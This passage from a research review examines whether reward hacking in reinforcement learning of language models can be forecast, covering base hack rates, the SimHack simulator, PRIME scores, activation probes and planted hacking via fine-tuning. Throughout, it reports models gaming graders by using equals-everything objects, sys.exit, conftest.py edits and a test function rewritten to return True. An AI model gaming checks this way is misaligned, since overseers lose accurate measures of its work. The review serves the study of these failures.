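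All of this happened on hard problems. On easy ones nothing took hold, although some exploits had exposures of up to 9.4, well above the 1.92 that was the lowest to succeed on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues explain the difference by the advantage: where most answers earn reward anyway, an accepted hack gets only about 0.7 to 0.8, against 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems. They also propose a score that takes this into account,

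$$\frac{\hat p\,(\text{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting checkpoint's answers that the judge accepts. On the 24 runs with their four core judges, this score separated exploits that took hold from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.974 for exposure. They treat it as a secondary analysis, since they didn't list it among their main tests.

The study gives little direct evidence about comparing checkpoints. Exposure correctly predicted the winning exploit in all nine starting checkpoints that had a winner to predict, but each prediction compared exploits within a single checkpoint. All nine also descend from one base model. The closest the study comes to comparing checkpoints is with three that trained against a judge that was hard to fool. Only one of them had an exploit with exposure above 1.92, and only that one learned to hack. The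 three runs from checkpoints without planted junk never hacked. These results favour the base rate as a predictor, but the researchers had built in the differences in base rate.

### The part played by chance

Even a good estimate of the base rate leaves the outcome of a single run uncertain. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a small puzzle world and models of about ten million parameters trained from scratch. The behaviour was a legitimate move that the model rarely tried, rather than a hack, but the training problem is the same. They counted the groups of rollouts in which the move would succeed at least once. If one rollout uses the move and succeeds with probability $q_i$ on problem $i$, a group of $N$ rollouts contains a success with probability $1-(1-q_i)^N$, and summing this over the whole run gives the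 expected number of successful groups.

Across 400 runs, the model had an even chance of learning the move when the expected number of successful groups was about 35. The chance was one in ten with 10 expected groups and nine in ten with 80. Within a run, the model tended to learn the move for all the puzzle rules or for none. In one set of 210 runs, it learned the move for none of the nine rules in 138 runs and for all nine in 53.

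The rarest moves became even rarer, because the model's usual move kept earning reward and training strengthened it. None of 90 runs learned a move that appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the games used for pretraining. This qualifies Prime Intellect's conclusion that rare hacks just take longer to learn, which is based on words no rarer than about 1 in 640 and a task that rarely discouraged them. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the move that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly as the count of groups predicted. The threshold of 35 changes with the learning rate and model size, so it can't be assumed to hold for a coding model.

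The count also helps explain why the number of rollouts per prompt matters. In the puzzle world, splitting the same number of rollouts into fewer, larger groups made learning less likely, because a second success in one group adds little. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt made hacking start earlier, but they kept 16 prompts in every step. Their larger groups therefore meant more samples overall, and each of the 16 groups was more likely to contain a hack.

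If the base rate is too low to measure by sampling, its trend may still be informative. EleutherAI's indirect estimates were far too low, but their trend over successive fine-tuning checkpoints perfectly separated the exploits that later emerged from those that didn't. Because it relies on these checkpoints, the trend isn't available before training starts, and EleutherAI cautions that the prediction task may have been unrealistic.

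### Simulating the run

Deng and colleagues found that a higher base hack rate does not always lead to an earlier onset of hacking. Their 325 runs, an unusually large set, covered 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts, with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B as starting models. The loophole was the replaceable `run_tests()` in 305 runs and the printed examples in the other 20. Because they used only two starting models, their finding shows that a higher rate can go with a later onset, but not how often it does.

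Their remedy, SimHack, simulates the training run without running the language model. It keeps a small table with one row per prompt, listing the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else, and calculates how these probabilities change during training.

It begins with samples from the starting checkpoint. For each prompt $i$, SimHack converts the observed frequencies into log-odds against the "other" category:

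$$Z_i = \left[\log\frac{p_i^{\text{correct}}}{p_i^{\text{other}}},\ \log\frac{p_i^{\text{hack}}}{p_i^{\text{other}}}\right]$$

These stay fixed, and everything that training changes goes into an offset $\Delta_{i,t}$, which starts at zero. The probabilities at step $t$ are $\text{softmax}([Z_i + \Delta_{i,t},\, 0])$, where the softmax function turns log-odds back into probabilities that add up to one. If a prompt produces hacks 0.1% of the time, the hack offset has to grow to about 6.9 before half the answers are hacks, assuming the ratio of correct to other answers doesn't change. A prompt with no observed hacks would give the logarithm of zero, so SimHack substitutes a small positive probability, which makes the starting point for such prompts partly an assumption.

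At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws the rollouts' categories at random from the current probabilities. It gives each rollout a reward and normalises it within its prompt, as GRPO does. The draws then determine an update for every prompt in the table, including the ones that were not in the batch:

$$g_t = A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t$$
$$\Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t = \rho_t\,(1-\beta)\sum_{s=0}^{t} \beta^{\,t-s} g_s$$

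The term $b_t$ adds a push toward or away from a behaviour, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the shift $\Delta$ that has already built up ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry). Because $\Delta$ starts at zero, the first change must come from $b_t$. The sum smooths the updates by averaging in earlier values of $g$. The fitted number $\beta$ controls how quickly those earlier values fade, and $\rho_t$ follows the recipe's learning rate.

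To get $A_t$ and $b_t$, SimHack gives each pairing of a prompt with a behaviour two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other prompts and one for how it responds to them. A hack on prompt 12 can raise the hack probability on prompt 700 a lot and on prompt 701 hardly at all. The researchers fit these lists to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same random prompt order, by making the simulated probabilities match the categories of real rollouts at each step. They then froze the fitted numbers, sampled the starting probabilities of Qwen3-4B and simulated each new recipe 100 times to get a spread of possible onsets.

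### Eight recipes and one starting model

The main test had eight recipes for Qwen3-4B, with ten real runs each. The researchers repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half. They used five as the outcome to predict and the median onset of the other five as a competing forecast. The errors below are relative to the observed median onset.

| Recipe | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
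| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, first shuffle | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second shuffle | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better than five real runs did, with a rank correlation between predicted and observed median onset of 0.85 versus 0.67. The ten reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours, not counting the sampling of starting probabilities, while a single run of the larger model used about 49.

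The zeros in the top row probably come from censored runs. Without that row's recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs. Including the recipe also improves the ranking, because a recipe with a lower learning rate is easy to place last.

A simulation can beat real runs of the same recipe in this test because the median of five runs is noisy, and that noise affects both the rival forecast and the outcome. Any single forecast must miss the two halves of a split by an average of at least half the distance between them. The halves are 26.9% apart, so the lowest achievable error is near 13% (a little lower for forecasts on the early side, since the error is relative to the observed onset). SimHack's 12.9% error is about as low as this test allows, and some of that may be luck.

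A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over needs to know how early that might happen more than when it typically happens. The researchers therefore also scored forecasts of the step by which hacking has taken over in 20% of runs, penalizing late predictions more heavily than early ones. SimHack's forecasts were only slightly better than estimates from five real runs (a loss of 0.079 against 0.083), and they were worse on three of the eight recipes.

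The curriculum test used eight prompt orderings, four ordinary ones and four that the researchers designed by hand to delay hacking and then selected by simulation. In real training, models given the selected orderings started hacking much later than models given the ordinary ones, and before onset they solved 4.7% more problems in relative terms. The rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79, only slightly above the 0.76 that a forecaster would average by putting all four designed orderings after the four ordinary ones and guessing the order within each set. The researchers did not train on the hand-designed orderings they rejected after simulation, so their design ideas may explain the delay as much as the selection does.

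All eight recipes in the main test start from Qwen3-4B, so its base hack rate predicts the same onset for all of them, as does a probe on its activations. The test therefore shows that recipes matter and that a simulator can predict their effects, but not whether a base rate or a probe would rank different checkpoints correctly. The closest evidence is a single transfer between two models from the same family, in which dynamics fitted on the 0.6B model carried over to the 4B model once SimHack had the larger model's own starting rates.

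### When frequency is a fair guide

Prime Intellect's word results are easier to reconcile with the failures that Deng and colleagues report when other differences between the runs are considered. The forest-story runs shared a model, a prompt and a bonus, so mostly the word's frequency changed, whereas two checkpoints can differ in many ways besides frequency.

Suppose checkpoint A hacks in 0.2% of its answers and solves 60% of the problems, while checkpoint B hacks in 0.1% and solves 10%. In a large group, a rewarded answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, where $q$ is the share of answers that earn reward. This is about 0.8 for A and 3 for B. Multiplying each advantage by the hack rate gives B's hacks nearly twice the initial push of A's, even though A hacks twice as often. A difference in skill alone can produce this effect, but the numbers here are invented, and nobody has shown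 that the effect explains the reversal in SimHack's data.

The exploit's relation to the task also affects when hacking takes over. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against a judge that gave a bonus for a planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise in the answer. Hacking began in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. With the same starting model and an instruction-following dataset, hacking took over at step 116 when the bonus was for particular words and at step 478 when it was for self-praise.

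Wang and colleagues compared these onsets with an odds ratio measuring how strongly the feature was associated with good answers. Hacking tended to start earlier where the association was stronger (the rank correlation over the six runs is −0.83). In those runs, the ordinary task reward would already be making the feature more common before the bonus had much effect. They calculated the odds ratio from the first 60 steps of training, so it can't yet be used to predict hacking before training starts. They suspect that hacking never took hold in two of the settings because the features were too rare, so frequency may well have mattered too.

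Whether hacking takes over can also depend on how many prompts accept the same hack. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. About 13% of the starting model's rewarded answers were wrong. GRPO cut that share by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem, but raised it by about 66 points when the same wrong answer earned reward on all 64. The problems share one set of weights, so training on a problem that rejects an answer makes that answer less likely on the others too. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

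This may explain an exception to the rule that the most common exploit at the start comes to dominate. In the environment where the grader checks only the printed examples, Deng and colleagues found that genuine but flawed attempts that happened to pass were fairly common at first. Hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet they came to dominate. Hard-coding the examples works on every problem, whereas a bug that happens to pass helps with only one. Li and colleagues studied identical wrong answers, not a shared way of producing them, so applying their result here is a guess.

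Most of what the hack rate leaves out is easy to measure before training. The same samples can be used to measure how often the checkpoint earns reward honestly, how often the grader accepts each hack, and on how many prompts the grader accepts it. The score proposed by Lyu and colleagues already combines the first two of these with the hack rate, so it is a stronger baseline for a probe to beat than the hack rate alone.

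## Readings taken from the model during reinforcement learning

A hack rate measures only what a model does, but a model may also come to understand its grader's weaknesses. Beigi and colleagues tested whether this understanding, which they call Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME), grows before hacking does. Their forecasts run from one point in reinforcement learning to a later one, never from a checkpoint taken before that training began.

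They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, with GRPO on 3,200 competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite. Three tricks can defeat this suite: returning an object that equals everything, calling `sys.exit` to end the program before a test can fail, and adding a `conftest.py` file that changes how the tests run. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on this suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

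### Questions about a finished solution

PRIME has three components: judging whether a solution does the intended task, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and explaining how it could pass the grader while failing the task. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each component from 0 to 5. In an audit of 600 examples, the judges agreed with each other on 94% of the labels, and human annotators agreed with them on 92%.

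The judges grade the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it submits a rollout, and its replies to direct questions about a finished solution. These questions cover whether the solution is correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether some concrete mechanism would let it pass despite failing the task. A third measurement uses the model's activations as it reads the same questions.

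The chain of thought omitted about 33% of the exploit reasoning that the direct questions drew out. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought understates what the model can work out. That may be true, but the questions also help the model by mentioning a limited grader and asking for a mechanism. A model that had never considered cheating might still spot the flaw when asked.

The forecasts use the replies to direct questions about a fixed set of known hacks, $D_{\text{hack}}$. At training step $t$, the PRIME score is

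$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{hack}}|} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{hack}}} \mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,t} \ge 4 \;\text{and}\; P_{i,t} \ge 4 \;\text{and}\; E_{i,t} \ge 4\right]$$

where $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the grades for judging correctness, predicting acceptance and explaining the exploit. If a checkpoint gets at least 4 on all three for 35 out of 100 known hacks, its score is 0.35. The components overlap without being the same thing. Predicting acceptance and explaining exploits have a rank correlation of 0.58, while judging correctness and explaining exploits have one of only 0.28.

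Despite its name, the correctness grade measures how clear a verdict is, not whether it is right. The judges don't see any test results, and under their instructions a clear assessment earns a 4 and one with task-specific reasons earns a 5. A model could therefore earn a high grade by arguing confidently that the equals-everything object sorts a list. This is a bigger problem in the next set of results, where the correctness grade appears on its own, than in the joint score, where the model must also explain how the solution passes despite failing the task.

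### Understanding before frequent hacking

The components appeared in the order that the researchers expected, and all of them came before sustained hacking.

| Approximate step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judging correctness passed 0.25 |
| 47 | Predicting acceptance passed 0.25 |
| 103 | Explaining exploits passed 0.25 |
| 124 | The PRIME score passed 0.35 |
| 164 | The hack rate reached 25% for two consecutive evaluations |

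The pass rate on the complete test suite rose to 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hack rate levelled off at about 65%.

At step 40, after the correctness component had crossed its threshold, the model still classified 82% of the known hacks as correct solutions and only 11% as wrong. By step 200, it classified 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. So at step 27 the model had mostly learned to give clear verdicts, and it learned to give accurate ones much later.

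The model also began hacking well before step 164. In one example from the paper, it uses the equals-everything object at step 40 and presents it as a legitimate way to satisfy the comparison. At step 140 it writes that the same trick doesn't solve the problem but that the tests will accept it. The PRIME score rose before hacking became frequent but after it had begun, so the model may have learned to explain exploits partly by producing a few and earning reward for them. EleutherAI's early exploits, which looked accidental, also fit this order. A developer watching a run could still use a warning that comes 40 steps before hacking reaches 25%, but a reading taken before the run comes before the model has had any such practice.

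The length of the warning depends on the thresholds. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold a descriptive choice and report that nearby values give the same ordering.

### A forecast or a clock

To test whether the score helps predict later hacking when the current hack rate is already known, the researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by both quantities and looked up the hack rate 20 steps later.

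| Hack rate now | Low PRIME score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

In every row, checkpoints with higher scores hack more later. Checkpoints that currently hack less than 5% of the time but have high scores later hack more than low-scoring checkpoints in the bottom row (37% against 25%). On these figures, a developer who looked only at the current hack rate would worry about the wrong checkpoints.

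The score may predict onset only because it rises steadily through training. Among checkpoints that hack less than 5% of the time, those with high scores are probably the later ones, and later checkpoints are closer to onset whatever their score. The paper's other forecast has the same problem. It predicts onset in about 40 steps when the score is 0.35, but the average run reaches 0.35 at step 124 and onset at step 164, so the forecast may only restate the average curve. The table controls for the current hack rate but not for the step number, and the paper reports no forecast that uses the step number alone.

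There is some reason to think the PRIME score predicts hacking better than the step number does. Rising from below 5% to 37% in 20 steps takes at least 1.6 percentage points per step. On the paper's main trajectory, hacking grew by about 0.9 points per step between steps 164 and 180. The checkpoints in the top right cell must therefore come from runs in which hacking rose faster. If onset varied between runs, the step number would be a poor guide, and the PRIME score might really have distinguished runs in which hacking was about to rise sharply. Comparing checkpoints from different runs at the same step would show whether it did.

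The number of runs also matters because checkpoints from one run all lead up to the same takeoff, so they share one outcome. The paper gives averages over runs but doesn't say how many there were. A run that reaches onset at step 164 can supply at most 164 checkpoints if the researchers save one per step, so the 200 presumably came from at least two runs. With a checkpoint every five steps, they would come from about six runs, and the table would rest on about six outcomes rather than 200.

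Beigi and colleagues asked each saved checkpoint questions unrelated to coding and measured how often it gave misaligned answers. The PRIME score explained 77% of the variance in this rate and rose about 45 steps earlier. A shared time trend weakens this result too. They argue that the lead counts against such a trend, but when two quantities both rise during training, one usually rises first even if neither affects the other.

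### Knowing about a hack and using it

At about step 180, when the model hacked in 40% of its answers and had a score of 0.74, the researchers copied it and continued training each copy under a different reward. In each of three copies, they blocked two of the exploits and left a different one open. Sixty steps later, the open exploit made up 85% to 91% of all hacks in each of these copies. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. The score therefore seems to respond to what the grader currently rewards, as well as to exploits the model has already practised.

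After the switch to the true reward, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. Before the switch, a score of only 0.55 had meant that sustained hacking was about 20 steps away. The same forecast would fail after the switch because the true reward gives no credit for hacks. The score also stayed at 0.73 in a branch that blocked all three exploits.

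This supports the objection that the score measures whether a model can recognise a hack rather than whether it is inclined to use one. A good security engineer would also do well on these questions. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, another model the researchers trained, also support the objection. It ended with the highest PRIME score in the comparison, 0.82, but hacked less, at 48%, than the other instruction-tuned models.

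Finished agents can also recognize a shortcut and still take it, or take it without showing any awareness of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine learning tasks with an optional shortcut, which they didn't take in 42.9% of runs. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs where they took it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its hacking runs and submitted the result anyway. Kimi K2.5, however, showed no awareness in 47.1% of its 34 hacking runs. A test that requires a model to explain the hack could miss an agent like that.

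The next step of the reward-switch test provides the best reply to the objection. After 80 steps under the true reward, Beigi and colleagues restored the exploitable one, and the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This fast relapse would be expected if the model's latent propensity to hack had stayed high while it had almost stopped hacking. A developer would have underestimated the risk from the 3% hack rate alone, and could have judged it better from the score of about 0.73.

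The comparison with 164 steps exaggerates the effect, though. The model still hacked in 3% of its answers when the exploitable reward was restored, which gave GRPO plenty to reinforce. If the original run ended near step 200, its hack rate began its main rise at around step 140 and took roughly 24 steps to go from a few percent to 25%. The second climb started from a similar rate and took about as long. The remaining hacks might therefore be enough to explain the quick return, even if the model's understanding of the grader played no part.

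Restoring the exploitable reward in the random-reward branch could have separated these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. In that branch, the PRIME score fell towards 0.15 over 70 steps, while the model still produced hack-like answers 4% to 7% of the time. It had at least as much hacking left as the true-reward branch but a far lower score. A slow return to hacking would therefore have suggested that the score carries information beyond the hack rate, while a fast one would have suggested that the remaining hacks were enough for hacking to return quickly. Random rewards may also have damaged other abilities, so a slow return would need to be interpreted with care.

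### Directions built from a model that already hacks

The activation measurement uses the same direct questions on a fixed set of tasks and solutions, which includes honest answers and ordinary failures alongside hacks. The researchers record the activations at the last token of each question, before the model replies. They then let it reply, have the judges grade the reply, and compute a direction for component $k$ at layer $\ell$:

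$$v_{k,\ell} = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid y_k \ge 4) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid y_k \le 1)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations and $y_k$ for the grade. A checkpoint's reading is the average length of its activations along this direction. The researchers take all the directions from step 200, because high and low grades were both common by then, and apply them unchanged to earlier checkpoints.

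The directions separated high grades from lower ones on held-out examples, with AUROCs of 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting acceptance and 0.85 for explaining exploits. Leaving out an entire kind of exploit lowered these only slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86, and shuffled labels gave results near chance. Applied to earlier checkpoints, the directions place the appearance of the three components at steps 22, 43 and 96, four to seven steps earlier than the direct questions do. This lead is small and depends on thresholds for two quantities with different units. The paper's forecasts of future hack rates use only the replies to direct questions, so they don't test the activation readings.

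Step 200 is 36 steps after onset. A developer choosing among untrained checkpoints has no hacking model to build the directions from, and building them for each candidate would require running the training that the reading is meant to forecast.

Applying a direction computed late in training to an earlier version of the model can also mislead. Suppose activations have two coordinates. At step 200, questions with high grades average (3, 1) and those with low grades average (1, 1), so the direction lies along the first coordinate. If the model carried the same distinction in the second coordinate at step 40, the reading would show no difference, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the ability had not yet appeared. When a component seems to emerge during training, the change in the reading might therefore be partly due to the model's representation turning towards its final direction.

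Such directions can move when a model is trained further. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a base model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version that others had trained with GRPO. In each model, a direction perfectly separated reasoning problems from factual questions, but the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Some of that change may come from differences other than GRPO. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the accuracy of fixed probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, and a linear map (plus a constant shift) between the old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy. Fitting this map required no labels, only the activations of both models on the same texts, so researchers could use one to check the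 backward readings of PRIME.

Other directions barely change during reinforcement learning. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a version of their study of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, Wu and Tang (2026) built each concept's direction from 60 pairs of general sentences, none about code. Directions built from the models before and after reinforcement learning had cosine similarities of at least 0.99. Projections onto the "shortcut" direction separated hacking rollouts from others with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions for verbosity, formality and code style. A method like this can start from a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning, but a reading that rises along with hacking may detect it without predicting it.

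*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for traits such as sycophancy from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and added them to the activations of the finished model, which then showed more of the trait. The earliest directions had this effect even though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. A direction can therefore rotate substantially during pretraining and still work, so rotation alone doesn't invalidate PRIME's backward readings. But pushing a finished model towards a trait doesn't show that a checkpoint with a higher reading would acquire the trait sooner.

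*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) fitted a classifier using only a benign fine-tuned model and a fully hacking one. When the classifier was applied to models fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, its average score rose with the share of hacking examples, though less clearly in Qwen than in the other two model families. The signals the paper calls "early" appear early in an answer, in models that have already been fine-tuned.

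*Breaking Bad* (2026) builds a measure of how badly a task is going without using hacks as training examples, and finds that it rises as failed attempts accumulate. Based on experiments that changed the corresponding activations, the paper reports that this state drives hacking. The state may explain why a model turns to a hack midway through a difficult task, but this is again a forecast within one attempt. To forecast which models will learn to hack, researchers would have to compare the state across checkpoints and then train those checkpoints.

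Beigi and colleagues used ablation, which removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction, to test whether their own directions cause hacking. Removing all three PRIME directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions, directions from shuffled labels or a direction for coding success did. Accuracy on coding tasks without an exploitable grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, so general damage to coding ability doesn't explain the drop in hacking. Removing the coding-success direction lowered that accuracy to 0.44.

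The ablation also reduced partly correct solutions that the leaky tests accept and increased ordinary failures, so the directions seem to help the model satisfy its grader by honest means as well as dishonest ones. The result is good evidence that the directions affect hacking when the model writes its answers. The ablation doesn't test whether a larger value before training would make a model learn to hack sooner.

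### When the output already gives the answer

A much smaller GRPO experiment shows that a probe can be almost perfectly accurate and still add almost nothing. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted the total from treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never produced that total, so there was nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then put the wrong total in the prompt, presented as someone's earlier attempt, added an example that copied it, and lengthened the problems to eight terms. Within about five steps, the model copied the number every time, and its true accuracy dropped from 64% to zero.

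A probe on the activations from the generated answers identified hacks with an AUC of 0.998, but the size of the answer alone gave 0.98, and checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right 100% of the time. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was only 0.565. When the experimenter required written working, which made bare copying worthless, the model got better at arithmetic, going from 78% to 91%, rather than learning to disguise its copying. These were single runs of a very small model. The probe also sorted answers from a checkpoint that already hacked, so its failure before the answer is little evidence of how well a probe could forecast hacking over training steps.

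The experiment does show why accuracy should be compared with a simple baseline. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that the AUROC of probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias fell by 8 to 38 points when researchers removed the text that revealed the behaviour. Nabi's perfect separation of reasoning from factual questions is likewise less impressive because a classifier that used only the words reached 0.991.

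PRIME's questions contain the complete solution, including the exploit, so the visible code could account for some of the decoding accuracy. Beigi and colleagues partly address this by showing that the directions also work on examples without hacks. The text also can't explain why the readings rise during training, because the questions stay the same. A more serious problem is that the model's own reply gives nearly the same timing without requiring access to activations. Activations would therefore have an advantage in forecasting only if they added information that the reply doesn't provide.

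### Scores before the first training step

Beigi and colleagues trained seven models, so they could have compared each model's score at step zero with the step at which it began to hack, but they report only scores from the end of training.

| Model | Final PRIME score | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

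Among the Qwen models, those with higher scores hacked more. But the larger models had practised the exploits many times by the end of training, so their scores may be a result of hacking. The smallest model may be too weak both to find exploits and to explain them, which is a problem for any comparison between different models. The 7B score is the one the researchers give for the base version, while their main 14B model was instruction-tuned. Instruction-tuned versions scored higher than base versions in all three families where the researchers compared them, so size may not account for the whole difference between 7B and 14B.

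The closest figure to a starting value is about 0.15, which the researchers call the honest baseline when describing how the 14B model's score fell under random rewards. This single value is not enough to tell whether models that start higher begin hacking sooner.

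## Tendencies planted by fine-tuning

Researchers can create checkpoints with different latent propensities to hack by fine-tuning copies of one model on examples that contain different amounts of hacking. They then know in advance which copy should have the stronger tendency, which they wouldn't know with ordinary checkpoints. Two studies plant hacking this way. One follows the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning under an exploitable reward, and the other uses fine-tuning as a substitute for reinforcement learning.

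### An arithmetic game with editable tests

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models puzzles based on the game Countdown. A puzzle might ask for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number exactly once. The model receives two Python files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and one with a function that checks the answer. It has to return both files, so it can edit the check as easily as the answer. One trained model returned roughly this:

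```python
# solution.py
numbers = [6, 83, 96, 10]; target = 57; expr = ""

# test.py
def verify_solution(numbers, target, expr):
    return True
```

The exploitable reward is 1 if the returned check accepts the returned answer and 0 otherwise, with a basic reward for formatting on top. The true reward tests the answer against the original numbers and target. A model with a wrong answer can only pass by changing one of the files, so honest mistakes don't end up labelled as hacks. (Before it replaced the check, the model wrote that a search of simple combinations had found no solution. There is one: 83 − 10 − 96/6.)

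The researchers first trained eight off-the-shelf models, with three to eight billion parameters, directly on these puzzles with GRPO. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at arithmetic. With only two hackers among eight models, it would be hard to show that any measurement taken before this training predicted which ones would hack.

For the fine-tuning, the researchers collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that earned the exploitable reward. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it occasionally rewrote the check instead, and the filter let these answers through. About 1.2% of the final set, or roughly 190 examples, were hacks. Nobody asked o4-mini to cheat, and developers often filter training examples by outcome, so the same contamination could easily happen by accident.

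The researchers fine-tuned the models on this set for five epochs (passes through the data) and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Hacks in about 60% of answers | Already hacked without it |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learns to hack | Already hacked without it |
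| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Doesn't learn to hack | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Doesn't learn to hack | Over 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Doesn't learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Doesn't learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Doesn't learn to hack | No sustained hacking |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Doesn't learn to hack | Near zero |

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that susceptibility depends on a mixture of capacity, architecture and pretraining data. Size seems to matter, but the researchers also trained the smaller models differently. They updated all of the smaller models' weights, but trained the 7B and 8B models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them.

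In the most informative comparison, run only on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers removed every hack from the fine-tuning set and repeated the rest of the procedure. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried on this model. So the model doesn't hack without fine-tuning or after fine-tuning on honest solutions, but it hacks almost every time if about 190 of the 15,599 fine-tuning examples are hacks.

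This doesn't establish that the tendency was hidden before reinforcement learning. The paper describes the fine-tuned models as starting from a hack rate of nearly zero, but a rate of 1% would also look like nearly zero on a graph. A model that reproduced the proportion of hacks in its examples would hack in 1.2% of its answers. The paper gives a batch size of 32 with eight rollouts, which probably means 256 rollouts per step. At a hack rate of 1.2%, about three of those would be hacks, and a check with 1,024 samples would find about twelve. Anyone who sampled the model before reinforcement learning might therefore have seen the planted tendency, and an ordinary base hack rate might have predicted the result.

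### Changing the dose

Comparing off-the-shelf models can't show what causes hacking. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in pretraining data, architecture and everything else their developers did, and any of these could explain why one hacks and the other doesn't. If a researcher instead fine-tunes copies of one model on data containing different numbers of hacks, the copies share the same earlier history, so that history can't explain differences between them. Testing several amounts is better than testing one, because a steady rise in hacking with the number of hacks in the data is hard to attribute to a quirk of one dataset.

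Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, with hacks making up 5%, 10% or 20% of each set. They raised the percentage by replacing honest solutions with hacks, so the amount of training stayed the same.

| Model | Hack rate after reinforcement learning, 5% dose | 10% and 20% doses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80%, reached more slowly | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45% to 52% |
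| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45% to 52% |

In all three models, hacking rose most slowly at the 5% dose. The paper shows one curve per dose and mentions no repeated seeds, which matters because Deng and colleagues saw onset vary between runs of a single recipe. If the dose made no difference, the 5% run would still be the slowest in all three models about one time in 27, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But these nine runs are not enough to estimate how much earlier a given dose brings the onset, and the 10% and 20% doses don't clearly differ from each other.

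The number of available hacks may partly explain that. The filtered data contained about 190, but a 20% dose needs 400. The researchers either collected more or repeated some, and the paper doesn't specify which. If they repeated some, the 20% set had no greater variety of hacks than the 10% set.

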